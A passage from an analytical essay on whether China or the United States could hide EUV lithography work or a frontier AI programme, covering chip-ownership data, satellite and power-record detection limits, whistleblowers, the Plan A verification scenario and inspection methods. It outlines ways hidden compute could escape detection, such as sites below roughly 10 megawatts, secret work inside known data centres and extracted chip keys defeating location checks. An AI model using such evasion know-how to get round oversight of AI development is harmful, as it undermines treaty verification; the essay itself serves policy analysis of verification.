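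The merger of rival teams suggests that the state can concentrate its scarce engineers, which would help with EUV. But the Japanese parts and German lenses show that it still can't replace foreign suppliers for the easier type of machine, and I expect replacing them to be harder for EUV mirrors.

### The claims of October 2026

On 9 October WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography. His statement is weak evidence of a prototype, since the goal was already public and a company without a prototype could have said the same. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 seems enough. Combined with 1.1 for the July reports, it would raise the illustrative 85 per cent to 88, or the 79 per cent to 83.

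A week later a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its output as just over 15 watts and says the company expects to commercialise it in three to five years. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, 40 times as much. The company claimed that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese, but the remaining 10 per cent could include the parts hardest to replace.

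Chinese researchers have reported results higher than fifteen watts. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by another method, according to Tom's Hardware. Lin Nan's team has a source that converts 3.42 per cent of its laser energy into EUV light, but commercial use needs roughly 5.5 per cent. The October demonstration is therefore no reason to expect commercial production sooner.

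The information also came from people who wanted attention. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that China may be publicising prototypes to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. Ahn recalls that China drew attention a few years ago with a DUV machine, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production. He adds that a South Korean company, Esol, could truthfully claim to have printed a pattern with its own EUV source, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

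These motives make public claims poor evidence of success, and the claims are also a poor guide to the secret project. A government can let a start-up show a weak light source while it hides a better one. Public results set a minimum for what China can do, and the Shenzhen machine could be well above it. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for the first wafer exposed on that machine before the 2028 deadline. Outsiders may not hear about it at once. If the delay is as long as the prototype's, a wafer exposed in late 2028 would not become public until the second half of 2029.

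## Whether a state could hide an advanced AI programme

A state with enough advanced chips, made in its own factories or smuggled in, could develop AI in secret. It would also need electricity, buildings, skilled people, data, and algorithms (the methods by which a program learns from data). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as detectable and countable, because large-scale AI development takes big clusters of machines. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share.

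Outsiders can estimate a secret AI programme's hardware much better than its ideas. Chips leave sales records, and the buildings that house them need power lines and cooling. Skilled people leave gaps in the scientific literature when they stop publishing, although many AI researchers now do so for commercial reasons. An algorithm may leave no trace at all, like the public-key encryption that a few mathematicians at GCHQ worked out in some short reports.

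### Hidden buildings and hidden work

A government can hide a whole data centre, or it can do secret work inside a known one. Satellite images can help find a hidden data centre, but they can't show what the chips inside a known one are doing.

A country with a large commercial AI industry would find it much easier to do secret work in a known data centre than in a hidden one, because the known one already has the chips, power supply and staff. If outsiders search such a country for hidden data centres and find none, they learn very little about whether it has a secret programme. The same search is more informative in a country with few AI chips, where a serious project would have to import chips and build a facility to house them.

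### Counting the world's chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the best public estimate of how many chips unknown owners could hold. It starts from Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

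Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The million is a judgement, and they don't calculate how many of the 4.5 million chips a determined investigator could trace. They treat it as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. At their figure of 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, a million chips would draw a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. Nobody could easily hide that in one place, so a single hidden cluster would almost certainly be much smaller.

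The limit covers only chips without a known owner. A government that can give orders to a known owner could use many more, and the records would still look correct. The ownership data may also omit some smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, more than half as many as the data attribute to the country.

An investigator may also know that a company bought 50,000 chips but not which building they are in. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had located the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though its coverage has grown since.

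### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine what would distinguish data centres of different sizes from ordinary buildings. The table summarises their analysis for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Chance of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good |
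| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost none |

The change between the first two rows comes from the cooling towers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them is unusual enough to deserve a closer look. A container with 100 chips would not stand out, because 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have the same kind of air conditioning.

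The 10-megawatt boundary is based on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a test, the software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records offer a second way to search, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. Smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines alone. The records can still narrow a list of suspicious buildings, but an outsider needs the electricity company's help to see the records, and a state hiding an AI programme is unlikely to allow that.

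Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Underground and underwater sites are easiest to notice during construction. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty.

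### Whistleblowers

People who work at a site can fill some of these gaps. A technician may know how many racks arrived and when, and a researcher may know what the model is for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because governments have used both before and both can test many kinds of claim. These include claims about secret work at a known site, which satellites cannot check.

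The chance that a whistleblower will come forward is hard to estimate. If 1,000 people know about a secret AI project, Grimes's formula gives a 4 per cent chance of exposure within ten years with his lowest estimate of how often people leak, and 89 per cent with his highest. Smaller sites also need fewer staff, so the sites that satellites miss have the fewest potential witnesses.

Human sources may become more valuable as AI spreads. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and disinformation widespread, so agencies will rely more on human agents. But that disinformation could include forged documents from imaginary whistleblowers. An investigator would still have to check what a source could have seen, which officials failed to do with Curveball.

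### How much could China hide under an agreement?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to supervise AI development together. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Chipmakers would send new chips only to licensed data centres, which inspectors from both countries could visit. The two governments would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move the chips to licensed sites.

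The forecasters then estimated how much computing power China could keep out of the scheme. They think a well-run Chinese effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. They put the chance that the true figure lies in this range at 80 per cent.

The range assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins and that the United States carries out its side competently. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because American officials might have strong suspicions long before they had proof. Alexander gives the hidden share as 1.5 per cent, slightly above the top of the range, so his figure is close to a worst case.

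Even a small percentage of the world's chips can be a large number. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The forecasters' median was 1.5 million before they allowed for the chance of detection, and the covert project in their story has about 500,000.

The forecasters think it very likely that the other side would eventually detect a project of that size. They are very confident that no such project exists by 2040 in the scenario, because governments then have reliable lie detectors and can check what a data centre is doing without learning its owner's secrets. That confidence depends on technologies that nobody has yet made work. The forecasters also had different intuitions about covert projects and still describe themselves as very uncertain.

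The estimate assumes an agreement that does not exist today, so it should not reassure anyone about the present. Smugglers may have taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, which is roughly 3 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in the ownership data and more than twice the top of the estimate's range. The comparison is rough because one figure adjusts for the power of each chip and the other may not. Many smuggled chips are also sold openly inside China, so an inspector could find some of them.

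### Would better algorithms make a small stock dangerous?

According to Alexander, the forecasters calculate that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an AI that could give China a decisive advantage, mainly because the open projects are so much larger. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research, which gives the open projects 200 times the research computing power of a covert project with 500,000.

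Several readers objected that better algorithms could close this gap. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, and they might find one that works on modest hardware. *Plan A* requires AI companies to publish their research, so a secret project's staff could read about such a method as soon as everyone else.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the rate of improvement. If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the time before the covert project can repeat work that once took all the open projects' computing power is:

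years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

With a ratio of 200, the wait is 7.6 years if efficiency doubles every year, 4.8 years if it triples and 2.3 years if it improves tenfold. These rates are illustrative, and the waits assume that the covert project can use every improvement. Normally the open projects would improve too and stay ahead, but in the scenario they pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, while a covert project could keep going.

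The forecasters reply that the plan deliberately slows algorithmic progress. Ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, so the two governments would get most of their improvement from larger training runs. Some advances are also hard to copy from a paper because they may depend on a company's huge library of practice tasks for its models, on software adapted to particular hardware, or on a great deal of computing power.

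This is a good answer if AI progress continues to depend mainly on scale, but a poor one if somebody discovers a much more efficient kind of learning, because the plan would already have made the idea public. Alexander accepts that such agreements become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, so the plan is meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

Some critics would rather restrict computing power and let algorithms improve, which might be easier to enforce. But one of the forecasters points out that if governments dismantled most of the world's chip industry, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be much more dangerous, because nobody else would have many.

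### Inspections, interviews and supplier records

Most of the verification proposals begin with chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. One reason is that several smaller data centres may soon be able to train a model together, so inspectors could not concentrate on giant buildings. Another is that very few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory they need.

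Supplier records would give inspectors a list of chips and buyers. Inspectors could then visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They might also be able to verify the location of future chips remotely. A server would send the chip a request and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret cryptographic key, because a different device could then send the replies in its place.

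Visits are more practical for large sites than for small ones, because there are far fewer large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Teams that could inspect 500 sites a year would need less than three years for the large ones but 20 to 60 years for all those above 0.1 megawatts. These totals leave out any building that its owner doesn't call a data centre.

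Inspectors must also find out what known chips are doing, and one method is to account for their time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on machines that both sides trust. If they can account for 98 per cent of the time, 1.4 million chip-hours remain unexplained. Teague and colleagues describe 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which comes to 21 million chip-hours. A cheat using all the unexplained time would need about 15 months to match that. Whether this gap is acceptable depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Better algorithms reduce that amount, so they weaken this check too.

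Another method limits the connections between chips. Training usually requires large groups of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Inspectors could let the chips within each group of 128 communicate freely but restrict the data entering and leaving the group. Each group could still serve customers but would be a very inefficient part of a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

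Inspectors can use interviews to test the results. If the register lists routine commercial work but three engineers separately describe a military project, inspectors know where to look next. The engineers may be wrong about the project's purpose, but it is hard for a state to give an innocent explanation for a false register.

Scher and Thiergart survey technical methods, most of which need years of development. They argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology, so an agreement would not have to wait for it. The cost seems manageable. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about *Plan A* gives a figure of less than $10 billion for the first equipment, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. IFP, an American think tank, wants industry and government to build a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration.

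Nearly all these checks require the suspected country's consent. IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without that consent. Until a state agrees to inspections, outsiders have only weaker evidence from sales records, images and staff who disclose information.

### Private companies already keep their best models back

Outsiders usually judge AI progress by testing the models that companies release. This evidence is out of date even for private companies. In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to the report, both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released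 safely. One option under discussion was to keep future models for internal use.

The gap will widen if AI research speeds up. If the public sees models six months late, cutting the doubling time from six months to three would turn a twofold underestimate into a fourfold one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the possibility of such a speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

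Much of the evidence on such a speed-up is not public. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how the company's staff used the models.

These companies want customers and investors, so they have strong reasons to show what they can do. They also let an outside organisation examine some of their secrets. A state programme may have no customers and allow no outside assessment. If it publishes nothing, outsiders should expect to know even less about its models than about Anthropic's, and its absence from public benchmarks is no evidence that it is behind.

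A state's silence about its AI programme isn't evidence that the programme is ahead. A better guide is a range of capability estimated from the programme's likely resources. The bottom of the range is what anyone can do with published methods and freely available models. What the best private laboratory could do with the same number of chips and similar staff is near the top. A state with 50,000 chips would probably struggle to match a company with a million, unless it had much better algorithms.

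A government could obtain a company's unreleased model by agreement, legal compulsion or theft. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than developing one, so a state could have a very capable AI without a large programme of its own. An estimate of the state's AI capability based only on its chips would then be too low.

### What the public knows about American and Chinese state AI

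The public record on American work consists mostly of plans and leaks. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon wanted to train military models on classified intelligence. Existing systems could answer questions about such material, but training would build the secrets into the model, and security experts worried that users without the right clearance might then see them. The Daily Perspective was a small news site that has since closed, so its report is worth following up but isn't proof. The leaked $9 billion request for intelligence agencies' AI chips is stronger evidence of secret AI work, but the agencies wanted the chips to run models, not to develop them. Neither the report nor the request shows that the government is secretly building a model to rival those of the leading companies.

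Chinese military interest in AI is also public knowledge. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds evidence that the Chinese military is seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models. It also predicts that the military will use AI for surveillance and deepfakes. These findings make some secret work very likely, since few armed forces publish details of such systems, but they don't show that China has a secret project to build the world's most capable AI.

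Some experts doubt that China's leaders want such a programme. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thinks they want to spread AI through many industries and services. Published plans support his view, but they are weak evidence against a secret project, because a government running one could publish the same plans.

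The boldest claim is that the huge military construction site south-west of Beijing may hide an AGI programme. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an online essay, argues that the site is large enough for an AI data centre, has underground space and would be heavily guarded anyway. All this may be true, but it shows only that the site could house a data centre. A military command centre would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so these features barely favour one explanation over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

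There is good public evidence that both governments use AI in secret, but not that either has secretly built a model more capable than the leading companies' best. How much this lack of evidence should count depends on the kind of project. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that a state has such a project at 10 per cent. If the project would need a new site with several hundred thousand chips, outsiders might have had an 80 per cent chance of noticing it by now, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If it could use part of a known data centre, the chance of noticing it might be only 10 per cent, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 9 per cent.
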